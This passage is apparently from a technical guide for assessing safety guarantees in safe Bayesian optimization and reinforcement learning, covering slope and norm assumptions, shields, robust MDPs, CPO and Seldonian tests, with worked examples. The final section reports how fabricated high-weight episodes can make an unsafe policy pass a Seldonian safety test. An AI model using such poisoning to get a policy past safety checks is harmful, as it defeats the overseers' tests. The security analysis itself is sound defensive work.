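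LoSBO has other drawbacks. It has not been proven to find the best safe setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases, although they saw none. Setting the slope limit too high slows LoSBO, just as setting the norm too high slows SafeOpt. In the drone example, setting L to 20 shrinks the accepted distance from 0.45 to 0.045. Both methods also work on a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB applies the same safety rule without a grid.

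### Checking a slope limit

A slope limit is a weaker assumption than a norm bound. For the usual smooth kernels, a norm bound already limits how much the score can change between two settings, but a function with a sharp corner can satisfy a slope limit and have no finite norm. Engineers can also discuss a slope in physical terms, such as metres of clearance lost per unit of the controller setting. Fiedler and colleagues (2025) suggest deriving the limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and domain experts may be able to supply or challenge it.

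If measurements at two settings a distance d apart differ by more than L·d + 2E, at least one of the two limits is false. Suppose the drone scores 1.0 at the first setting and 0.2 at a setting 0.2 away. The difference of 0.8 exceeds 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the engineer should stop the optimization.

If the true slope is 4, a first step of 0.2 leaves the score at 0.1 or more, so the drone is still safe when the data show a steep fall. With a first step of 0.45, the error may show up only through a violation. LoSBO tends to choose uncertain settings, which are often at the edge of the accepted region, so it makes sense to cap its early steps.

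Small steps do not help if the function becomes steep further on, which is a realistic danger for controllers. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a fixed number at every step. If that number is 0.9999, the distance slowly shrinks, and after 100,000 steps it is less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. If the number is 1.0001, the distance grows without limit, and after 100,000 steps it is about 22,000 times what it was. The slope is greatest around the point where the system becomes unstable, which safe experiments are designed to avoid, so a slope estimated from safe trials may be much too low.

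### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) still relies on the norm but tries to estimate it from the measurements, whereas SafeOpt keeps its first guess throughout. It generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, allowing for noise, and computes the norm of each. Its bound is the average of these norms plus a margin for having drawn only a finite number of functions. In an example with a true norm of 1, the method required a bound of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

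The bound is guaranteed to exceed the true norm with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. The program builds these functions from random coefficients, whose range the user chooses. Tokmak and colleagues say the assumption can fail when this range is too small, the true norm is very large, and there are few measurements, because the random functions' norms may then all be too small. The user no longer has to guess the norm, but still has to guess a suitable range for the coefficients.

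The 2025 paper also proves that the resulting optimization is safe. It sorts the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest and uses the largest that remains. The assumption is now that the true function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same probability distribution. With the settings in the paper's experiments, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that all trials are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This allows a risk of about 11%, compared with 1% in the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues.

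In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, a rate of 1%, while the theorem allows 10%. In another example, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials with a bound of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time with a bound of 25, while the new method stayed safe and found the best setting. The new method also adjusted reinforcement learning policies without a violation in six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander exposed to wind, and tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 safe trials.

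These results make the method more credible than a guess, but they do not show that its assumption holds. The 200 test functions came from much the same kind of random procedure as the functions used to estimate their norms, whereas a drone's score function comes from its motors, its software and the air around it. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the true function, and that their random functions amount to a prior belief about that function.

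They also object that LoSBO's slope and noise limits are usually unknown, and that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate from data as a norm. The example of the unstable system supports their objection. But LoSBO requires a limit that someone can defend without estimating it from trials on the machine, and for some machines physics provides one. In those cases, LoSBO's assumption is the easier one to check. Otherwise, estimating the norm may still be better than setting β to 2, but an assessor should allow for considerable doubt about the result.

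A method can drop the smoothness assumption if some violations are acceptable. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method whose guarantee holds regardless of the safety constraint's properties. However, the guarantee limits only the rate of violations, to a level above zero that the user chooses. At a rate of 2%, it allows one unsafe trial in 50. That may be acceptable for a robot that falls onto a mat, but not for a patient's brain stimulator.

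### Gaussian-process shields

Recent work still relies on Gaussian processes. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common to model the constraint with a Gaussian process and to test only where safety is highly probable. Some shields for reinforcement learning also use Gaussian processes, but to predict the machine's motion instead of a score.

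*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) lets an agent learn such a model while it acts. Before each action, the shield predicts where the machine would go if a backup controller took over after that action. For each of the next steps, it computes a region that should contain the machine. It allows the action only if all these regions are safe and the last lies inside a set of states where the backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely.

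The proof relies on "the usual regularity assumptions for GP-based learning" (GP stands for Gaussian process). One assumption is that the model's error never exceeds some multiple β of its estimated uncertainty. To justify this, Goodall and Belardinelli cite a formula for β that again requires a bound on a norm. As an alternative, they assume that the true dynamics are a random draw from the Gaussian process and have a known Lipschitz constant.

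The published algorithm uses neither quantity to set the size of its regions. It multiplies the standard deviation by a number z taken from the normal distribution. Most of the experiments use a tolerance of one in 100,000 per step, which makes z about 4.26. This is larger than SafeOpt's customary 2, but it is also a constant that does not depend on how smooth the dynamics are. If the norm were 10, as in the tests of SafeOpt, the formula would require a multiplier greater than 10.

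By the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks. It had some early in training, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to a model that was not yet well calibrated. The theorem assumes calibration, so it does not cover this period. If a machine learns in the real world, an assessor should ask how the engineers will know when this period is over and what will keep the machine safe until then.

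## Checking the model of the environment behind a shield

A shield's guarantee applies to its model of the environment. If a real gust can push a drone two cells off course and the model allows for only one, the shield may approve an action that causes a crash. An assessor therefore needs to know how the shield uses the model and how much errors in the model can affect which actions it approves.

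### Working backwards from harm

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with a delivery drone on a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. Suppose the drone can fly north or east, and a southwest wind may turn either move into a move to the northeast. For a shield with an absolute guarantee, the designer ignores how likely the wind is to do this and treats it as an opponent trying to cause a crash. The computation has four steps:

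1. Mark every unsafe state, in this case every cell with a building.
2. Mark as dangerous every state from which, whatever the agent does, the environment can force a move into a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

A cell with buildings to its east and northeast is dangerous, because flying east hits a building and the wind can turn a flight north into a crash. If the row of buildings continues north, the cell above is dangerous for the same reason. The next cell to the west is then dangerous too, because flying east from it leads to one of these two cells, and the wind can turn a flight north into a move to the upper one.

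Every unmarked state has at least one action that leads only to other unmarked states, so a drone that starts in an unmarked state can stay out of danger indefinitely. The computation needs only a list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. Extra transitions on the list make the shield more cautious, but the shield can be unsafe if the list omits a transition that can happen.

Könighofer and colleagues tested such a shield in a simulator with two drones. The shield for the learning drone assumed that the other drone would steer to hit it. The learning drone never collided, and it learned its delivery task in a fraction of the time that an unshielded drone needed. The guarantee held whatever the other drone's strategy, but only if that drone moved in ways the model allowed.

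### Limiting the probability of harm

If a rare gust could carry the drone into a building from any cell, every cell would be dangerous and no absolute shield would exist. A probabilistic shield uses transition probabilities, a horizon of h steps and a threshold θ, which Könighofer and colleagues write as ε. Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For every other state it is 0 when h = 0, and otherwise

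x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The sum for a single action is that action's risk, and the shield allows the action if its risk is at most θ. Suppose flying north has a 5% chance of ending in a building and otherwise leads to a cell from which the safest policy still has a 1% risk. The risk of flying north is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, so a shield with θ = 0.05 blocks it.

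The horizon is usually finite because even a very unlikely event will almost certainly happen if the drone flies for long enough. But choosing too short a horizon is dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) simulated a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road was safe, and the other gave a higher reward but had some risk at every step. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, while no episodes were unsafe with a horizon of 100 steps or more.

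In another simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. With the threshold θ at 3% or 5%, the drone still learned to fly between the buildings, and it stayed a little further from the walls and earned more reward than an unshielded drone. With θ = 0, it flew around the buildings instead. The shields used the correct wind probability, so these results do not show how well they would work with a wrong one.

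### Small risks that add up

Even with a perfect model, θ may not limit the risk of a whole flight. In an example by Könighofer and colleagues, an agent makes four choices in a row. Each time, action A is harmless and action B causes harm with probability 10%. The specification allows a 10% total probability of harm, so a policy can take B at most once.

At the first step the shield allows B, because the agent could take A from then on and keep the total at 10%. If no harm occurs, the shield recalculates at the second step, gets 10% again, and allows B again. An agent that takes B all four times causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

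Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this but still prefer to judge each action separately. A shield could instead block B once the agent has taken it, but they consider such shields conservative and hard to compute, and note that they restrict an agent because of risks it has already survived. An assessor who needs a limit for the whole flight should check which kind of shield the engineers have built.

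Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the total probability of harm, there is an environment in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the limit is 50%, and chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and an action that certainly causes harm.

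A policy that is harmful in only one room, left or right, meets the limit, but a policy that is harmful in both causes harm with certainty. When the agent chooses the harmful action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the action may interfere with a safe policy, and allowing it in both rooms permits an unsafe one.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up the risk that the agent has taken along its path and assumes the safest behaviour everywhere else. In the four-step example, the first B adds 0.1. The second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, since the agent has a 90% chance of getting that far. The total of 0.19 exceeds the limit, so the shield blocks the second B. But in the two-room example, this shield allows the harmful action in both rooms. Their pessimistic shield assumes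 the worst behaviour everywhere else. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

A third design starts by allowing only the safest actions, then permits further choices that the agent has tried, provided the worst policy it allows stays within the limit. It can update only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it could permit the harmful action in the left room after the agent entered it, and do the same in another episode for the right room. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but the agent's policy would cause harm every time. The design's main weakness is that it may need a very large number of recorded choices before it permits much.

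### How model errors grow over time

All the calculations so far assume that the transition probabilities are correct. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If a drone slips with probability 3% and the modelled probability is 2%, the distance is 0.01. To measure the model's error, let ε be the largest such distance between the true and modelled distributions of next states, over all states and actions.

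A per-step error of ε can change the probability of harm within H steps by at most Hε. The proof compares two copies of the drone, one in the real world and one in the model, that start in the same state and follow the same policy:

1. As long as the copies have the same history, they choose the same action.
2. One can draw their next states jointly, so that each copy has the right probabilities and the two states differ with probability at most ε.
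3. Over H steps, the probability that the copies ever separate is therefore at most ε + ε + … + ε = Hε.
4. If they never separate, either both come to harm or neither does. Their probabilities of harm can thus differ by at most Hε.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument in one of its proofs. The bound is pessimistic when errors are harmless or cancel out, but it can be nearly exact. For example, if the model gives slips zero probability, but they actually occur with probability ε per step and always cause a crash, the true risk is 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is close to Hε when Hε is small.

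If the wind in the 20-step example displaced the drone with probability 10% instead of the modelled 5%, Hε would be 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the bound would guarantee nothing. For the bound to guarantee that model error adds at most one percentage point of risk over a 1,000-step flight, ε must be at most 0.00001.

### What a hundred trials can establish

Suppose a drone has flown 100 steps beside a wall without slipping towards it. Dividing slips by steps gives an estimated slip probability of 0, so a shield that uses this estimate treats slipping as impossible.

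A Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of probabilities that are reasonably compatible with such counts. For zero slips, the upper end u of the two-sided 95% interval is the slip probability at which 100 trials would have a 2.5% chance of producing no slips:

(1 − u)^100 = 0.025, so u = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036

At 3.6% a step, the chance of at least one slip in 20 steps is 1 − 0.964²⁰, or about 52%. The true risk may be far lower, but 100 clean trials cannot rule out a figure this high. More trials reduce it in proportion:

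| Trials without a slip | Upper limit per step | Chance of a slip in 20 steps at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.74% |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 0.074% |

Lowering the upper limit to the 0.00001 in the earlier example would take about 369,000 trials of that one state and action without a slip. A model also contains many transitions, and if each has its own 95% interval, there is a good chance that at least one interval is wrong. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all the transitions. With 10,000 transitions, each gets 0.0005%, and the upper limit after 100 trials without a slip rises from 3.6% to about 12%.

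The bound on the slip probability also depends on the formula used. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity. It puts a margin of √(ln(2/τ) / 2n) on each side of the estimate, where n is the number of trials and τ is the permitted error probability. For 100 trials and τ = 0.05, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, almost four times the Clopper-Pearson limit for zero slips. Both formulas assume independent trials and an unchanging slip probability, so a hundred trials on one calm morning are little evidence of the slip probability on a windy afternoon.

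### Robust shields

A robust shield plans for the worst values in these intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect the intervals into a robust MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a set. They then compute w(s), an upper limit on the probability of harm from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible and the probabilities are as bad as the intervals allow. For unsafe states w(s) = 1, and for all others the exact value satisfies

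w(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) · w(s′) ]

The right-hand side is called the robust Bellman operator. A computer applies it repeatedly until the values converge. The safety proof also holds for values that are too high, as long as applying the operator does not raise any of them.

The shield also keeps a violation budget, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur, to stop small risks from adding up. Before each action, the agent assigns every possible next state s′ a new budget of at least w(s′). The worst-case average of these new budgets must not exceed the current budget.

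Suppose the drone starts with a budget of 10% and flies one step beside the wall. It slips with a probability of at most 3.6%, and a slip means a crash, which needs a budget of 1. If v is the budget left when it doesn't slip, then 0.036 × 1 + 0.964 × v ≤ 0.10, so v is at most about 6.6%. After a second such step, at most about 3.1% is left. That isn't enough for a third step, so the shield forces the drone away from the wall or lets it take the step only with some probability below 1.

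In the earlier four-step example, one use of action B reduces the budget from 10% to zero. The budget also solves the two-room problem, because the agent must divide it before it knows which room it will enter. It can allocate 1 to one room and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both.

The soundness theorem states that if every true transition probability lies in its interval, then every policy that complies with the shield keeps the total probability of harm within the initial budget. This applies during training as well as afterwards. The probability that all the intervals are correct is at least 1 − ψτ, where ψ is the number of transitions and τ is the permitted error probability for each. An assessor therefore has to consider both the budget and ψτ, which limits the chance that sampling error has made any interval wrong.

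Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with shields built on point estimates, meaning single best guesses for each probability. They used six simulated tasks, including versions of Pacman, and collected between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With small and moderate samples, the point-estimate shields often failed to meet the required safety level, though their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met it throughout. Their agents earned less when data were scarce, but came close to the results of a shield with a perfect model as data increased. In a version of Pacman with slippery movement, the smallest samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit.

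The evaluation used only 15 episodes per configuration on each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the probability of harm would be 7.9%, which is above the 5% limit in the ordinary Pacman task. The experiments give good reason to distrust point estimates, but they are too small to show that a robust shield meets a strict limit, so we have to rely on the theorem and its assumptions for that.

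### Transitions that nobody has seen

One of those assumptions concerns transitions that never appear in the data. Even if the drone has never been blown backwards in 10,000 trials, the interval for that transition's probability still extends above zero. Without further knowledge, the shield has to allow for a small chance of jumping from any state to any other, including the unsafe ones. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two ways to avoid this. One is to assume that the transition graph is known, which means that the possible transitions are given and only their probabilities are uncertain.

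The other is to assume that every transition that can occur has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower limits for the observed transitions from a state and action add up to more than 1 − p_min, they leave too little probability for another transition. With p_min = 1%, 100 trials that all end in the same cell are not enough, because the lower limit for that cell is only 96.4%. Raising it above 99% takes 368 such trials, at 95% confidence for a single interval. But if one gust in a thousand blows the drone backwards, the assumption is false, and 368 trials will probably not reveal it. The engineers need a physical reason for the value of p_min they choose.

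Collecting the data can also be difficult. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled every action in every state from a simulator, which is impossible with a real drone beside a wall. When the samples come from a simulator, the theorem accounts for how they differ from the simulator, but not for how the simulator differs from the real environment.

Galesloot and colleagues work instead from a fixed set of records made by an earlier policy. They assume a known transition graph and known unsafe states, and also compute worst cases over intervals. The intervals are wide where the earlier policy seldom went, so the shield blocks more there. In four simulated tasks, each repeated 1,000 times, adding the shield to existing learning methods helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman task with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all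 unshielded runs.

Their theorem is weaker than the one with a violation budget. It guarantees that, with high probability, each allowed action leaves it possible to keep the later risk within θ. It does not count risks already taken, so a policy that takes only allowed actions can still have a total risk above θ, as in the four-step example. It also assumes that every state has an allowed action. When a state has none, the program permits the actions closest to the threshold, and the theorem does not cover this case.

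### Shields that learn during training

When no records or simulator exist, the agent has to collect the data itself. Brorholt and colleagues start with a known transition graph but unknown transition probabilities. They count transitions while the agent learns and, by default, recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

As with SafeOpt, too much caution can keep a shield from getting the data it needs to improve. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens on 5% of steps, or about five unshielded random actions in a 100-step episode. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones. Their method is a way to reduce harm during training, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on that harm.

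The final policies were often much safer with a shield than without one. In a task where the agent flew close to a gravity well, an unshielded agent learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% for the default adaptive shield. In an aircraft task, however, the default shield led to policies that were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above its threshold of 5%. The agent first found an imperfect route and flew it repeatedly. The shield used worst-case estimates of risk, which were higher for routes the agent had hardly tried, so it kept the agent on the first route. An optimistic shield would have made the agent safer in this task.

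Updating more often did not make policies safer in every task. In the aircraft task, policies were unsafe in 12.9% of episodes with an update every 250 episodes and in 7.0% with one every 2,000. In the gravity task, they were unsafe in 0% of episodes with an update every 250 episodes and in 8.2% with one every 2,000. The default method of estimating intervals also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, unlike the wider Hoeffding intervals that Brorholt and colleagues tested as an alternative.

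### When the agent cannot observe its exact state

The shields described so far look up the current state in the model, which requires translating sensor readings into model states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library in which the user writes this translation as a short program. A mistake in the program can make the shield fail even when the model is correct. For example, if the program rounds the drone's position to the nearest cell, it may report a free cell while a rotor is over the edge of an occupied one. Engineers can test the translation separately by placing the drone at known positions, especially near the borders between cells.

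Sometimes the sensors cannot identify the state. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) uses shields that track every state the system might be in. After each action, the shield lists all the states that the action could have led to from any state on the old list, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if that action is safe from every remaining state.

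This method needs the transition graph and the possible observations, but no probabilities. A transition missing from the graph can cause lasting errors. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent in a maze moves one cell but sometimes slips and moves two. If the model left out the slip, the shield's list of possible positions would no longer include the agent's true position after the first slip, and the shield would go on protecting the agent from traps near the wrong cells. A run-time monitor can raise an alarm if the list becomes empty, because the model must then be wrong, but this check misses the error when the list is wrong but not empty.

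The computation also grows quickly. With 20 states there are more than a million possible lists (2²⁰ − 1). Carr and colleagues divide the environment into parts, compute a shield for each part and allow only the actions that all the shields accept. On a maze with 101 states, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. On one with 401 states, it finished in about 27 minutes, while computing a single shield for the whole maze ran out of time. The parts must together cover every state, and each must include the states just across its borders, because otherwise a hazard may lie in a gap that no shield covers.

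### Hazards the model leaves out

Intervals account for uncertainty about how likely the modelled transitions are, but not about whether the model contains the right states and hazards. If the map omits a crane, the shield will let the drone fly into it even if every interval contains its true value. More data would make this worse, because the intervals would narrow while the crane was still missing from the model, and the shield would permit more flights near it. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and add that no shield can ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

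Engineers deliberately leave some features out of the model, because a model of everything would be too large to compute with. They drop the features they consider irrelevant to safety. For example, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues removed the coins from their Pacman model, which left 4,624 states. Each coin they included would have doubled that number. The rules of the game make it easy to verify that coins cannot hurt Pacman.

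Checking the model is harder for physical systems. Könighofer and colleagues mention temperature as a feature that a drone's shield could ignore. That may be reasonable in a mild climate, but cold reduces the power a battery can deliver, and a drone with less power may fail to hold its position in a gust. Engineers who know about this effect can add temperature to the state or widen the intervals to include cold-weather flights. Otherwise, data from summer flights will give narrow intervals that miss the true values for cold weather.

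An assessor can ask the engineers to list every feature they removed from the model and explain why each one cannot affect any transition into an unsafe state. People who operate similar drones can then look for counterexamples, such as ice, a swinging load or a newly strung cable. The assessor can also take the path to harm described in each accident report and try to trace it through the model. If the model has no such path, the engineers need to add it or explain why this drone cannot take it.

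## Checking guarantees estimated from data

Some guarantees rely on samples of what a policy has done, such as thirty simulated flights or a year of patient records, and use no model of the environment. Such a guarantee can fail because the sample is too small, because it comes from the wrong conditions, or because the measured quantity is not the harm that matters.

### Training under a cost limit

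Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains a neural network to earn reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, presented it as the first general-purpose algorithm of this kind with a guarantee for every update. Each update looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward under two conditions. The predicted cost must stay within d, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. The algorithm measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action, averaged over states, and keeps it below a step size δ. (In this formula δ is not a probability of failure.) The guarantee is

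expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor. The cost advantage of an action is how much more later cost it leads to than the old policy would incur on average from the same state. ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The proof has four steps:

1. The exact difference in cost between the two policies is the average cost advantage over the states that the new policy visits, divided by 1 − γ.
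2. The algorithm only has data from states that the old policy visited, so it averages over those instead.
3. This substitution causes an error of at most 2γε / (1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the policies' choices.
4. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Since the average KL divergence is at most δ, the error is at most the second term of the bound.

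With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that term is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost of any policy is at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The theorem's bound is therefore far above the highest possible cost, so it guarantees nothing. To bring the excess down to 1, the engineer would need a step size of about five billionths, two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical.

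Nobody knows ε before the update, and it can be much larger than 1. It would be small if the two policies nearly agreed in every state, but CPO limits only their average difference.

The theorem also assumes exact values for the old policy's cost and advantages, but the program estimates them from a batch of episodes. Suppose a batch has 30 episodes and the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 50. The standard error is then 50/√30, or about 9, so a measured average of 25 is compatible with a true average from 7 to 43. The program also replaces the cost with a linear approximation. If no update seems to meet the limit, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues added a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, as a safety margin for these errors.

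Newer theorems close only part of this gap. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to a different constraint, but the new bound also loosens as γ approaches 1 and omits estimation error. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes sampling error. If the current policy seems safe and the algorithm runs enough episodes, the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where δ is now a probability. This risk applies to each update, so an engineer would have to set δ to about 0.000005 to keep the total risk over 1,000 updates below 1%.

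### What constrained training has achieved

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to compare CPO with two Lagrangian methods. These methods subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, raising the penalty while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while below. They give no guarantee during training.

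Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on each of 18 tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps on average per 1,000-step episode. They divided each final policy's excess over the limit by the excess of an algorithm that ignored unsafe steps, then averaged the ratios across tasks. The two Lagrangian methods, which have no theorem, removed nearly all of the excess, with averages of 0.018 and 0.026, but CPO, which has one, averaged 0.593.

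Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, which had nearly met its limits on the easier tasks of 2017. They had also left out the learned safety margin. The Lagrangian methods kept cost low but earned only 24% and 33% of the unconstrained algorithm's reward, compared with 78% for CPO. With a four-legged robot, one of them earned no reward on average, and a robot that hardly moves can have a low cost because it has little opportunity to hit anything.

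These results are old, but whether an algorithm meets its limit still depends on the task. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5% on two of four navigation tasks, with rewards close to the best of the compared methods. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested three other constrained algorithms on a simulated racing task, again with a cost limit of 25. All three met the limit at level 0, but at level 1 every run exceeded it, with average costs from 45.1 to 133.0. None of the algorithms completed a stage of the route, even when they exceeded the limit.

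A Lagrangian method can also satisfy its limit at the end of training after breaking it many times during training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that such methods tend to oscillate around the limit, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers not to confuse Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter. If training happens on a real machine, an assessor should therefore ask for the constraint cost of every batch. If it happens in a simulator, the cost of the finished policy matters more, and engineers can measure that on fresh data because the policy no longer changes.

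### Testing a policy before releasing it

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed that a learning algorithm should limit the probability of returning an unacceptable policy. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with values above 0 being unacceptable, and a permitted error probability δ. The algorithm must satisfy

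P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A common design works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper limit on the candidate's g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if this limit is 0 or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

With δ = 5%, the chance of drawing a data set on which an unsafe policy passes is at most 5%. This is not the rate at which a policy that passes causes harm. In most applications g is also an average, so a policy with rare but severe failures can pass.

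Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy chose insulin doses before meals, and a new policy was unacceptable if it led to dangerously low blood sugar more often than the initial policy did. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned an unacceptable policy, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. A conventional algorithm often returned unacceptable policies, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar.

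The algorithm splits the data because it would otherwise tend to pick a policy that happened to look safe in the sample. If it considered 100 unsafe policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Engineers can reintroduce this problem by adjusting the algorithm after "no solution found" and testing again on the same held-out data. After five such attempts with unsafe candidates, the chance of a false pass could be as high as 23% if the attempts were independent. An assessor should ask how often anyone has used the test data. Engineers who plan a series of attempts can divide δ among the attempts.

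The formula for the upper limit has its own assumptions. Thomas and colleagues mention Student's t-test, which requires the sample average to be normally distributed, and Hoeffding's inequality, which only requires independent results within known bounds. The table compares their 95% upper limits on the probability of harm after 1,000 independent runs with the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is designed for counts.

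| Harmful runs in 1,000 | Student's t-test | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 4.9% |

If no run is harmful, the results don't vary and the t-test gives a limit of zero. Suppose the user permits harm on 0.05% of runs, and the candidate causes it on 0.1%. The candidate has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without harm, and would pass a test that it should pass at most 5% of the time. The t-test is therefore a poor choice for rare catastrophes, though it works well for frequent, mild harms.

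The guarantee also counts "no solution found" as a safe outcome. This is reasonable if a hospital can keep its current treatment policy, but less so if that policy is already failing. Another limit, noted in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), is that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but cannot regulate a policy that someone else has trained.

Finally, the test data must be representative, but a patient's response to insulin may change with age or exercise. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites work by Chandak and colleagues that extends the approach to environments that change over time. This extension must still assume something about how the environment changes, because past data cannot rule out a sudden change.

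### How a few bad records can defeat the test

Trying an untested insulin policy on patients would be dangerous, so the test data often come from the old policy. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by multiplying the result of each recorded episode by a weight, which is the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.8 where the old one took it with probability 0.4, that step contributes a factor of 2. An episode of 20 such steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or more than a million.

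The method works only if the old policy had some chance of taking each action that the new one might take. An old policy that always gave the same dose in the same situation provides no evidence about other doses. The probabilities used for the old policy's actions must also be correct, which is hard to check if the old policy was a doctor's judgement.

Because of the large weights, a single episode can strongly influence the result. Ozisik and Thomas, in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how many fabricated episodes it takes for a policy worse than the current one to pass a safety test. Using a small grid world and a diabetes simulation, they added fabricated episodes with the largest possible weight and the highest possible reward to 1,500 genuine ones. For the worse policy to pass, 49 fabricated episodes (about 3% of the total) were enough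 with ordinary importance sampling, and one was enough with weighted importance sampling.

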